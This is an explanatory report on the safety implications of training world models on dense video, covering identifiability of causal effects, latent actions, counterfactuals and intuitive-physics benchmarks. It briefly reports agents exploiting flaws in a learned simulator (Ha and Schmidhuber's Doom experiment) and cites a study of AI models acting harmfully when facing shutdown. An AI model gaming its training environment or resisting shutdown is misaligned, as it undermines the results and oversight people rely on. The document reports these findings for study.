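# Safety implications of training AI models on dense video of the physical world

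## What training on dense video means and why it might change risk

Dense video is continuous footage at or near its original frame rate, usually 24 to 30 frames a second. AI developers now train models on millions of hours of it. They hide part of the video, have a neural network predict the missing frames or a compressed description of them, and adjust the network according to its error. Language models are trained in a similar way, by predicting missing text. Developers hope that accurate prediction will require a video-trained model to learn how objects move, fall, collide and break.

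Many of these systems are called "world models", meaning learned models that predict how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. However, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), found no consensus on what such a model is, what it should predict or how to build one. World models matter for safety because their predictions of physical consequences can steer a robot, a car or a drone, and their mistakes can then injure people.

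### What video records and what it leaves out

Dense video records motion, contact, timing and the order of events, which captions and widely spaced still images mostly lack. For example, a glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimetres high. A caption can record that it fell and broke. Two still images taken a second apart may show the glass on the table and then pieces on the floor. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures about a dozen images of the fall, followed by the moment of contact and the scattering of the pieces.

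Dense video still leaves out a great deal. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), Wu, Luo and colleagues treat a video as a partial, lossy record of an underlying world. The world's state at each moment consists of all its objects, their properties and their relations. The next state depends on the present one and on any action that someone takes. The camera turns each state into a frame, and the model receives only the frames. These don't record mass, friction or the force of a grip, and they usually don't record the commands that moved the hand.

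*A Definition and Roadmap* lists regularities that ordinary internet footage contains. Objects persist when hidden, solid bodies keep their shape, and shadows move with the light. These regularities are unlabelled and mixed in the pixels with changes in lighting, texture, camera angle and background clutter. A network can lower its prediction error by learning either kind of pattern.

### Three training objectives

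Generating frames is the most familiar objective. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes how this works for Sora, a video generation model, which produces video frames from a text prompt, a starting image or both. One network compresses each training clip in space and time. The compressed clip is then split into small blocks, each covering part of the picture over a short interval. Training adds random noise to the blocks, and a second network learns to recover the clean ones. To make a new video, the model starts from blocks of pure noise and removes the noise, guided by the prompt. A decoder then converts the clean blocks into pixels.

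Latent prediction trains a model to predict a summary of missing video rather than restore the picture. The best-known examples are the JEPA models (joint embedding predictive architecture), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed. In the video version, as Tran (2026) describes in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, training masks out blocks of the scene across many frames, and the network predicts a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the missing part. Because a network also computes the target vectors, developers have to prevent it from giving every clip the same vector, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. This approach lets the model represent that a ball is falling without using capacity on the exact texture of the grass behind it, but nobody can look at the prediction and see whether it is right. *A Definition and Roadmap* therefore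 defends some reconstruction of pixels, because a restored picture reveals what the compression lost.

Action-conditioned prediction adds another input, the action taken. For example, in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 runs of a car-racing video game in which a program steered, accelerated and braked at random. One network compressed each frame into 32 numbers. Another learned the probability distribution of the next frame's 32 numbers, given the current ones, a memory of what came before and the action just taken. Internet video contains no such record of actions, so some developers, including Google DeepMind with Genie 3, have the model infer latent actions, which are action-like variables that explain the change from one frame to the next.

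Developers can combine these objectives. A model can predict either frames or latent vectors, and either prediction can also depend on actions. For example, a model can generate frames in response to a steering command. Developers can also train a model on video alone first, then on a smaller set of recordings that include actions, as Meta did with V-JEPA 2.

### What usually follows, and what follows if one acts

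If a kettle's lid often rattles shortly before somebody makes tea in kitchen footage, a model trained on that footage can learn to predict tea from the rattling, and will usually be right. But a robot that shakes the lid won't cause tea to be made. The footage supports an estimate of what usually follows a rattling lid, while the robot needs to predict what follows an intervention, which is an action that sets a variable from outside rather than observing it.

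The first quantity is P(next state | what the camera has recorded) and the second is P(next state | what the camera has recorded, do(action)), where "do" marks an action imposed from outside. The two were equal by design in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing game, because the program steered at random, so its steering carried no information about the track. But human drivers brake when they see a hazard, so braking and danger occur together in ordinary driving footage, and a model has to learn which causes which.

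A predictor can do well without the second kind of knowledge, as an example from outside video shows. The Chinese science feature *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The model produced plausible routes but did badly when the researchers required a detour.

### Planning, policy training and testing

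The oldest use of a world model is planning. A program proposes several sequences of actions, runs the model forward on each, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out the most promising sequence. Each run is called a rollout, a series of predicted states, each computed from the one before. Brown University (2026) reported LeCun as saying that a model makes planning possible once it can predict the world after an action. A robot that replans after every movement also receives new camera images, which correct some of the model's errors.

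A developer can also train a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, entirely inside rollouts. Ha and Schmidhuber tried this with a version of the shooting game *Doom* in which the agent had to dodge fireballs and earned reward for each time step it survived. They trained the agent only in the predicted game, then moved it to the real one, where it met the standard for solving the task, surviving more than 750 steps (about 20 seconds) on average. However, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the work, reports that agents learned to exploit imperfections in the predicted game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random so that agents could not reliably benefit from any single flaw. Choosing plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them is called model exploitation.

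Testing an agent in a world model is similar to training one there, but the model has to meet different requirements. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts a world model from the Dreamer family, originally built for training policies, to search for situations in which an already trained agent fails. The adapted model has to construct an episode from a proposed starting configuration, reproduce the agent's behaviour and predict whether the episode ends in failure. Training may only require the model to get common situations roughly right, but a safety test depends on rare ones. If the model gets those wrong, the test can pass an agent that should have failed.

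### From Craik to Sora

In 1943, before AI was a field, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before acting. AI researchers wrote such models by hand for tiny, rule-governed settings in the 1960s, and around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna system combined a learned model with planning and trial-and-error learning. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber showed that neural networks could learn a usable model from raw images of small games. Their racing agent averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to solve the task, but only 632 without access to the predictive network. In February 2024 OpenAI made a far larger claim for Sora, calling the scaling of video generation models "a promising path" towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world.

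### Who believes what

OpenAI based that claim on observations of Sora's output. People and objects moved consistently as the camera turned, a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger sometimes left bite marks. OpenAI said that these abilities came from scale alone, with no built-in notion of objects or three dimensions. It also reported that Sora did not model shattering glass accurately and that objects could appear from nowhere. The evaluation was qualitative and OpenAI withheld the details of the model, so the report showed that such clips existed but not how often Sora got the physics right.

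LeCun, who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, also believes that physical understanding comes from observing the world, but he rejects generating frames as the way to get it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that watching the world teaches a small child more about it than all the text on the internet teaches the largest chatbot. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* gives the arithmetic behind it. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. That comes to on the order of 10^14 bytes, comparable to the text used to train a large language model. The calculation is a fair reply to the claim that text must be the richer source because there is so much of it, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from footage. Successive moments of vision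 are highly redundant, so the byte count overstates the information. The child also spent those hours reaching, dropping and pushing things, which a model training on recorded video cannot do.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, is often grouped with LeCun as an advocate of world models, but the two differ on video. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Li divides the field into renderers, which output pictures; simulators, which output the geometry and physical state of a scene; and planners, which output actions. Video generators are renderers, and Li would not trust one to train a robot because a renderer "produces what a viewer would see, not what is". She considers simulation central, and it needs three-dimensional data with physical annotations, which is far scarcer than internet video. Both programmes have attracted money.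 AMI Labs raised over $1 billion, and the chipmaker AMD struck an $8.2 billion deal for World Labs in September 2026, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*.

The sceptics' main argument, like Li's remark about renderers, is that video models learn appearances. *A Definition and Roadmap* holds that a generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it loses track of hidden state or of what actions cause. The paper nevertheless describes video as the only source of physical data that scales far enough. 蒋 reports a broader doubt from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who says that researchers have not settled what a world model ought to model, and that nobody yet knows whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce general intelligence. Optimists and sceptics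 disagree about whether more footage and computing power will remove the physical errors or only the ones that viewers notice.

Another objection is to making video models the focus of safety work, whatever physics they have learned. Language models can already write and run code, use accounts and operate other software, and on this view text-trained models with tools carry most of the risk. People who want more attention for world models are the main ones to make this point, as a concession. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief that Li co-wrote, accept that many of the issues world models raise are familiar, since agentic systems already act without a person deciding each step. Tran writes that the risks of language models "have not gone away", and she cites a study of AI models resorting to harmful behaviour when facing shutdown,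 which tested only text-based agents.

### What would count as a changed risk profile

A video model's understanding of physics does not by itself determine how much it changes risk. A model that predicts physics very accurately adds little danger if engineers and attackers already have simulators that work well enough for their purposes. A model that has learned only how things look can still do harm if somebody trusts it to certify a vehicle. The useful measure is marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

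New abilities would raise marginal risk, for instance if a drone could navigate by camera where satellite navigation is jammed and present methods work poorly. Wider access to existing abilities would also raise it. Tran observes that credible simulation of weapons and other complex physical systems has required both access to the real systems for testing and years of specialist work. Tran argues that a robust general world model, which nobody has built, could loosen both constraints but would not remove the need for physical tests. Zhang and colleagues also expect cheaper simulation, and count much of it as a benefit because more hospitals and cities could test their plans and car developers might need to film fewer public roads. Marginal risk can therefore be negative in some uses.

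Zhang and colleagues are most specific about new kinds of failure. Suppose a learned simulator understates how easily a car skids in rain. A driving system trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and if the developer tests the system in the same simulator, it will still score well because the test contains the same error. Conventional simulators can be wrong in the same way, but engineers write their equations and can inspect them, whereas a learned simulator's physics is stored in millions of network weights.

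Russell Wald, executive director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), draws a sharper contrast in the institute's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*. He says language models primarily create information risks, while errors in world models can injure people and destroy property. He is right about world models but understates the risks of language models that act through tools. His contrast would also make almost any robot look like a new category of danger, including those that run on older software.

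A clear rise in risk would not by itself show that dense video was the cause, because many of the systems in question also train on recordings that pair sensor data with actions, such as robot trajectories and vehicle fleet logs. Zhang and colleagues identify these recordings as the scarcest ingredient of world models. If a robot improves after training on both kinds of data, either could be responsible. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to hold the robot data fixed and vary only the video.

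## What watching alone can teach about causes

If two different worlds would produce exactly the same footage, no model can determine from the footage which one produced it, however large the model is or however long it trains. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. The effect of an action is often not identifiable from video.

### Two televisions, one video

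Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. Somebody outside the picture may be using a remote control, or the set may be broken and change channel by itself. Suppose the channel changes in 30% of observed moments, at random. At least three worlds fit this footage:

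| World | Viewer presses the remote | Channel changes after a press | Channel changes without a press | Changes in the footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working remote | 30% of moments | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Dead remote | Any share | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unreliable remote | 20% of moments | 70% | 20% | 30% |

A model trained to predict the video learns that P(change | past) is 0.3, which is correct in all three worlds. Someone about to press the remote needs P(change | past, do(press)), which is 1 with the working remote, 0.3 with the dead one and 0.7 with the unreliable one. The footage determines only the last column, a single number that depends on three unknown ones. Another thousand hours of filming would make the 30% estimate more precise but leave the other columns as uncertain as before. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, treats it as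 a standard result of causal inference that passive prediction does not determine what would happen under other actions unless the data contain interventions or the modeller adds assumptions.

Filming the viewer would help, because a model could then compare moments with and without a button press. But the model could still mistake the viewer's action for the cause if, say, a faulty set flickered just before changing channel and the viewer reached for the remote whenever the picture flickered. This is the same problem as with the driver who brakes on seeing a hazard.

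### What a second viewer adds

Suppose a second viewer watches the same television, and the channel changes in 80% of moments. If the remote were dead, the channel would have changed in 30% of moments for both viewers. If the viewers differ only in how often they press the remote, then pressing it must affect the channel.

The two rates still don't show how well it works. The remote may be perfect, with the viewers pressing 30% and 80% of the time. Or the first viewer may never press and the second may always press, in which case a press raises the chance of a change from 30% to 80%. Schur's paper asks when footage of several people, whom it calls demonstrators, would settle the matter. For a given present frame, it writes what the camera records of each person as a mixture:

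P(next | now, person) = sum over actions of P(next | now, action) × P(action | now, person)

The left side is observable, and the two factors on the right are not. Schur proves that the data determine both factors, apart from the names of the actions, under these conditions:

- Each clip carries a label for the person acting, and the number of possible actions is known.
- The next frame depends only on the present frame and the action, so the person's identity matters only through what they do.
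- There are at least as many people as actions, and no action's effect is a blend of the effects of others.
- People's habits are "sufficiently scattered", meaning that they differ widely enough to separate the actions.

The last condition is hard to meet. With two actions, it requires one person who always presses and another who never does. With more than two, every action must have some people who never take it in that situation. When the conditions hold, the correct explanation is the one that makes the effects of the actions as similar as the data allow. (Formally, it minimises det(TᵀT), where each column of T is the distribution of next frames after one action.) For the two viewers above, this rule would select the 30% and 80% explanation. If the remote were perfect, the rule would give the wrong answer, because neither viewer's habits were extreme enough to meet the last condition.

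This result applies to one present frame at a time. If effects also vary smoothly across a connected range of scenes, each action keeps the same label in all of them, and a small set of recordings with known actions can show which action each label refers to.

Ordinary internet video falls well short of these conditions. Different people own different televisions, so a high rate of channel changes may reflect a bad television rather than a restless viewer. The video also lacks extreme habits where they would be most informative. A model watching other people drive can't learn what happens when a car doesn't brake for a pedestrian unless it sees drivers who didn't brake.

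### Inferring the missing actions

Latent-action models try to recover actions without knowing who acted. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, describes the procedure, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced, in three stages:

1. Two networks train together on pairs of frames. An inverse model sees both frames and outputs a code, usually one from a short list. A forward model sees only the earlier frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame. The error falls when the code carries what the earlier frame doesn't reveal, such as whether a game character jumped or stood still.
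2. The inverse model labels the whole video collection with codes. A policy network then learns to predict the code from the earlier frame alone.
3. A much smaller set of recordings with real actions teaches an extra layer which code corresponds to which command.

Google DeepMind applied the idea on a larger scale in the first Genie (2024), which Wu and colleagues cite as an example of learning interactive environments from unlabelled video. Once such a system is trained, a person can choose the codes, and the forward model generates the frames that follow, much as in a video game.

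The list of codes has to be short. If a code could hold as much information as a frame, the inverse model could copy the whole later frame into it, and the reconstruction would be perfect even if the code didn't represent an action. Even with a short list, a code may end up meaning nothing if people always do the same thing in a given situation, because the forward model can then predict the next frame without it. A code can also stand for "left" in one scene and "right" in another.

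Lachapelle proves that a version of the training objective avoids these failures under certain conditions. There must be at least as many codes as actions, and different actions must always have different effects. Effects must change smoothly with the scene. The scenes in which people take each action must form one connected region, and the regions for any two actions must overlap. The proof also assumes that the current frame and the action together fully determine the next frame.

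That last assumption removes the television problem by ruling out sets that change channel at random. A latent-action model trained on the broken set could give one code to "channel changed" and another to "channel stayed". A user could then change the channel in the model by choosing a code, even though the real television's remote does nothing. The assumption is reasonable for many video games but much less so for street footage, where wind, passers-by and other drivers also change the next frame.

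### Other people's interventions

Defenders of video training can fairly reply that internet footage usually includes people, who push cups, slam doors and drop phones. Each of these actions is an intervention, even though the model didn't perform it. The footage also shows millions of people with different habits, which is the kind of variety that Schur's theorem uses.

Video contains some causal information, but it is still hard to learn from video what an action causes, because people choose their actions for reasons. They mostly lift boxes that they expect to be able to lift, so in footage, people who reach for a box nearly always lift it. A robot that tries to lift every box will succeed less often than the people in the footage.

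Some of the properties that decide an outcome are also invisible until somebody acts. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes that look nearly the same but differ in their physics. In one, a robot arm pushes a freestanding wall with the same movement each time, and the wall may slide or tip over depending on the floor's friction. In another, the robot pours liquid from one glass to another, and how long it should hold the glass tilted depends on how thick the liquid is. They argue that more passive video may make predictions look better without resolving such ambiguities, though they concede that rich interventions, purpose-designed measurements or strong prior knowledge of physics may resolve them. Because they chose scenes with a hidden variable, their examples show that the ambiguity exists but not how often a robot would encounter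 it.

A small amount of action data may fill much of the gap. Meta followed V-JEPA 2's video training with only 62 hours of robot recordings. The amount needed depends on what the model has already learned from video. If each latent action has the same meaning everywhere, a few labelled examples of each are enough, because the model only has to match each latent action to a real one. If the meanings vary from scene to scene, the labelled recordings have to cover the scenes as well, so training on video does less to reduce the amount of labelled data needed.

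How people chose the recorded actions also matters. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that learns to stack blocks from demonstrations. The right movement depends on the blocks and the gripper, not the tablecloth. The paper shows that a model can fit both the images and the recorded actions perfectly even when the tablecloth influences its movements. It also proves that, under further technical conditions, limiting how many features of the scene each movement may depend on removes this ambiguity. Adding a version of this limit to an existing robot controller raised its overall success rate in simulation and on a real arm.

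### What would have happened otherwise

Even complete records of actions leave one kind of causal question open, the counterfactual. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates it with a boat that a hidden current pushes off course. The effect of an intervention, such as heading north, is where the boat would end up on average across all the currents it might meet. A counterfactual is about one trip that has already happened, such as where a boat that headed east and drifted would have ended up in the same current if it had headed north.

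The paper proves that factual records, in which each event shows the outcome of only one action, cannot answer the counterfactual question without further assumptions. For example, suppose the drift on an eastward trip is a number u, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In one world, the same current would have made a northward trip drift by u, and in another, by 1 − u. Both worlds produce the same spread of drifts for each heading, so they produce the same records. But if an eastward trip drifted by 0.9, a northward trip would have drifted by 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

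A model that generates futures from random noise has the same problem. It can find the noise value that reproduces the observed trip and reuse it with the other heading. But training doesn't determine which noise values for "east" and "north" represent the same current, because reshuffling the values separately for each heading changes none of the model's predictions about the records.

The proof applies only to single events, and only where there is a hidden source of variation, since a fully predictable world has nothing to reshuffle. Ordinary training can still recover the average effect of each action if the recordings include the actions in question and those actions were chosen using only information the model also has, plus independent randomness. A robot can often choose its next movement from such averages. What would have happened in a particular case matters more after an accident,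 when investigators want to know whether a different decision would have prevented it.

The paper also offers an approximate remedy, which needs no retraining:

outcome under the other action ≈ observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the action taken

Suppose the model predicts that a boat heading east will finish 10 metres east of its start, but the boat finishes 10 metres east and 3 metres north. The current evidently carried it 3 metres north. If the model predicts 10 metres north for a northward heading, the corrected prediction is 13 metres north.

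The method works when the disturbance adds its own push instead of changing how strongly the command acts, and when the interval is short and free of collisions. For smooth motion under these conditions, the unexplained share of the disturbance's effect shrinks with the square of the interval's length. No method using the same information can make it shrink faster in the worst case.

The experiments used simulators, which can replay an event with the same disturbance and a different action. For each simulator, a predictor learned from about 8,000 recorded episodes, using features from ready-made image networks. The score was R-squared, the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explained. On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a liquid-carrying task), the correction raised R-squared from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor that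 knew the simulator's exact physics but not the observed outcome reached only 49–51%. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters swapped in outcomes from other events, so the gain came from what each outcome revealed about its own disturbance. A simulated underwater vehicle needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%.

The failures are more relevant to safety. When the disturbance changed the strength of the robot hand's motors, the corrected predictions explained at most 11% of the variation, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected ones. In a block-pushing task, where the block's motion depended on contact, the correction made predictions worse even when it used exact averages from the simulator. The paper lists braking on ice and a ball hitting a wall among the real cases that break its assumptions, and investigators would often be asking about such cases. The method also failed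 when applied directly to pixels in the boat example, where its squared error was almost six times that of predictions that ignored the observed outcome. A video generation model would therefore need a more compact description of the scene to use the correction.

Where a simulator is available during training, developers can supply the missing comparisons. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save the full state of a simulator, run it from that state once with an action and once with a reference action (usually doing nothing), and train a latent-prediction model on the difference. Compared with a control model that received the same runs as separate examples, this cut the error in predicted physical effects by 13.5% in one test with natural action sequences, and by about 20% in others where the physics changed. Models trained this way from scratch became less accurate at ordinary prediction,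 but fine-tuning an existing model avoided the loss. Developers can't collect such pairs in the real world because they can't reset it to an earlier state, so the technique depends on how faithful the simulator is.

### What capable agents must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its actions change its environment. They show this by extracting the knowledge from the agent's choices.

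In the television example, the agent's goal is to press the remote 100 times and satisfy either of two conditions: the channel changes at most k times, or it changes more than k times. The agent must commit to one condition with its first move. A competent agent will choose the more likely one, so repeating the test with different values of k shows where its choice switches. With the dead remote, it switches at around k = 30, which implies that the agent puts the probability of a channel change at each press at about 0.3. With the working remote, it keeps choosing "more than k" until k reaches 100.

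The theorem bounds the error of such an estimate. If the true probability is P, the agent handles goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the error is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. With the same n and δ, it is about 0.005 for P = 0.001, nearly five times the probability itself. A very capable agent can therefore have learned almost nothing about a one-in-a-thousand accident.

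The proof assumes that the agent fully observes a finite environment with fixed rules and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned such a model. It can choose the best action every time without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

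In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. The theorem covers tasks such as classification, where the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it does not apply directly to a robot moving objects. The 2025 paper adds that adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two variables always change together, an agent may reach its goals without knowing which causes the other, but it will need to know once something disturbs one of them.

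These theorems show that general agents need world models, but not how agents acquire them, so they don't establish that training on video would be enough. The agents in the 2025 experiments learned from records of states and randomly chosen actions in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. That is almost ideal data for learning causes, and internet video contains neither the full states nor the actions. Predicting video well also doesn't show that a model can achieve goals, so it isn't enough for the theorem to apply. If a robot trained mostly on video achieved a wide range of long-term goals under the theorem's conditions, it must have learned the effects of its actions, but it might have learned them from the video, from recordings of robots or from its own practice.

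## Tests of whether models notice impossible events

Researchers use surprise tests to check whether a particular video model has learned that a ball behind a screen still exists, which the theorems about capable agents don't settle. These tests compare the model's prediction error on a possible event with its error on an impossible one. In February 2025 Meta reported near-perfect scores on one of these tests. Four months later it published a harder test, on which the same models did little better than guessing.

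### From infants' gaze to prediction error

Psychologists devised surprise tests, known as violation of expectation, for infants, who can't yet answer questions. An infant watches two scenes. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side. The other is identical except that the ball never reappears. If infants look longer at the second scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing. Infants may also look longer at a scene simply because they prefer how it looks, so experimenters usually show them similar scenes beforehand to reduce that effect.

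For a video model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used it to test V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. From the first frames of a short clip, the model predicts the vector for the frames that come next. The surprise score is the distance between this prediction and the vector for the frames that actually followed:

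surprise = ‖predicted vector − actual vector‖

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The experimenters slide this window along each video, average the scores and count the model as correct if the impossible video in a pair has the higher average. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model never trains on labelled examples of impossible events, so high accuracy must come from what it learned by predicting ordinary footage.

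### High scores on simple scenes

V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of computer-animated scenes in which simple objects move behind screens. It reached 66% on GRASP, another simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel, which includes real footage.

As a control, the experimenters gave the same test to 20 copies of the network with random weights. These scored close to 50% on most properties, but 58% on the GRASP videos about whether an object has support beneath it. Some pairs evidently differ in ways that even an untrained network can detect. A smaller V-JEPA model scored 98% on those videos, so training made a large difference.

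VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, barely beat the untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal models (language models that also accept images or video). The multimodal models answer in text and have no comparable prediction error, so the experimenters showed them both videos and asked which was impossible.

V-JEPA did best on properties of single objects, such as whether they persist and keep their shape. On collisions and solidity, the smaller model did not significantly beat the untrained networks. A machine that moves among solid objects depends on understanding both. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects interact too rarely in the training footage and that the model's three-to-four-second memory is too short. They also say a learner may have to handle objects itself to understand how they interact.

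The amount of footage mattered surprisingly little. A model trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, repeated many times, scored over 70% on every IntPhys property. The type of footage mattered more, and a model trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored near chance. The paper concludes that a network can acquire intuitive physics without any built-in knowledge of objects. This is a reasonable conclusion from the IntPhys results, but it leaves open how infants acquire intuitive physics. The scores are somewhat inflated because the experimenters chose the number of past frames that gave the best result for each model and property.

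### A harder test with the same design

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is the harder test, built with a video-game engine. Its 1,416 videos last about ten seconds each and have realistic light and shadow, more varied scenes and, in many cases, a moving camera. They test whether models expect objects to persist, keep their form, move along continuous paths and block one another.

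Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick blocks the path, the ball should hit it and change course, and passing through is impossible. If the path is clear, the ball should roll straight on, and a sudden change of course is impossible. Each motion is therefore possible once and impossible once, so a model whose error is always higher for the same motion gets one pair right and the other wrong, for a score of 50%.

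Bordes and colleagues compared several models' scores on the old test and on the part of the new one for which they keep the answers secret:

| Model | Method | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, secret answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Prediction error | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Prediction error | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | Prediction error | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Prediction error | 59.4% | 53.5% |
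| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Question about each video | 56.4% | 56.1% |

People scored 92.4% on the same secret videos and 96.4% on the main set. Their task was harder because they judged one video at a time, while the prediction models only had to rank the two videos in a pair. V-JEPA 2's score amounts to 97 correct pairs out of 172, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18.

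The old scores also weaken Garrido and colleagues' earlier conclusion that predicting in a learned, abstract space was the key to V-JEPA's success. Cosmos, which Nvidia built to generate frames, got 85% on the old test, so other kinds of training can produce a high score there too.

### Footage from a child's point of view

Su, LeGris and colleagues at New York University tested whether internet video was the wrong kind of footage for learning intuitive physics. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), they trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Three children had worn the cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

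On IntPhys 2, this model scored 0.50, which is chance level. V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on 1.73 million hours of footage, about 3,700 times as much, scored 0.52. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 0.54, and a pixel-predicting model trained on the children's footage scored 0.53.

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of footage may not be enough, and they suggest adding records of the child's own movements. Every model scored near chance, even with thousands of times more video, so the test can't show which footage is better for learning physics. The childhood recordings also amount to only about 3% of a four-year-old's waking hours.

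### Why the scores fell

Complicated scenes and moving cameras don't seem to fully explain the drop in scores on IntPhys 2. On its easy subset, which has plain settings and brightly coloured shapes, V-JEPA scored 52% and V-JEPA 2 scored 54%, slightly worse than on the hard scenes. Both models also did somewhat better with moving cameras than with fixed ones. These subsets are small (the easy one has only about 50 pairs), so the differences between them may be chance, but scores were low even on simple scenes and with fixed cameras.

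Limited memory is a more plausible explanation. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2, and a V-JEPA model that handles 16 frames at a time may have to sample them far apart to include the moment when an object disappeared. It then loses detail about how the object was moving. Bordes and colleagues name memory as a notable possible cause, but comparing the two tests can't confirm this because their scenes, cameras and hiding times all differ.

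The surprise score is also noisy. When Su and colleagues plotted it frame by frame for two pairs of videos, the curves for the possible and impossible versions were nearly the same. The score is averaged over the whole clip, but a violation may last only a few frames, so small differences elsewhere can decide which video scores higher.

A more serious problem is that prediction error can reflect features of an event other than whether it is physically possible. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on simulated clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball stopped at the height of the platform in half the clips and kept falling in the rest. Stopping is impossible at the opening, and falling through is impossible at the platform. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping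 in both settings, which correctly identified the impossible event at the opening but not at the platform.

The experimenters also tried a fixed threshold above which an event would count as impossible. They set it on 24 scene configurations and applied it to 256 new ones. It was right 53.9% of the time on average, and it flagged about 69% of the normal clips, including every one in which a ball landed on a platform. An engineer might want to use prediction error as an alarm that stops a robot when something unexpected happens, but in this experiment such an alarm would have gone off during most ordinary events.

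On another set of physics videos, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered a smaller V-JEPA 2 model's average error, and replacing the clip with a single repeated frame raised it. A model's error on one video therefore doesn't measure how badly that video breaks the laws of physics.

A fixed preference for one motion can't explain V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys, because IntPhys also uses sets of four matched videos, and such a preference would have scored about 50%. The two results are consistent if V-JEPA learned to track objects for a second or two in uncluttered animations but can't do so when the conditions change.

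### Reading a model's layers

A model might contain the information that an event is impossible even when its prediction error doesn't reflect it. To look for this information, researchers freeze the model, record the numbers one layer produces for each video, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell possible from impossible videos using only those numbers. They then test the probe on new videos and repeat the process for other layers.

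Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, used probes to test whether the layers of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 distinguish possible from impossible events in the original IntPhys. Probe accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, and declined towards the output. An object's direction of motion became readable at the same depth as the jump, whereas its speed was readable from the start.

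The features that carried direction barely overlapped with those that separated possible from impossible events, whereas a conventional physics engine would store an object's velocity once and reuse it for every calculation. Direction was also spread across dozens of features. When the researchers altered one of these features, the direction that a probe read from the network stayed more than 80 degrees from the target. They had to alter all of them together to bring it within half a degree. It would therefore be difficult to inspect or correct a video model's physics by finding a single "velocity" variable.

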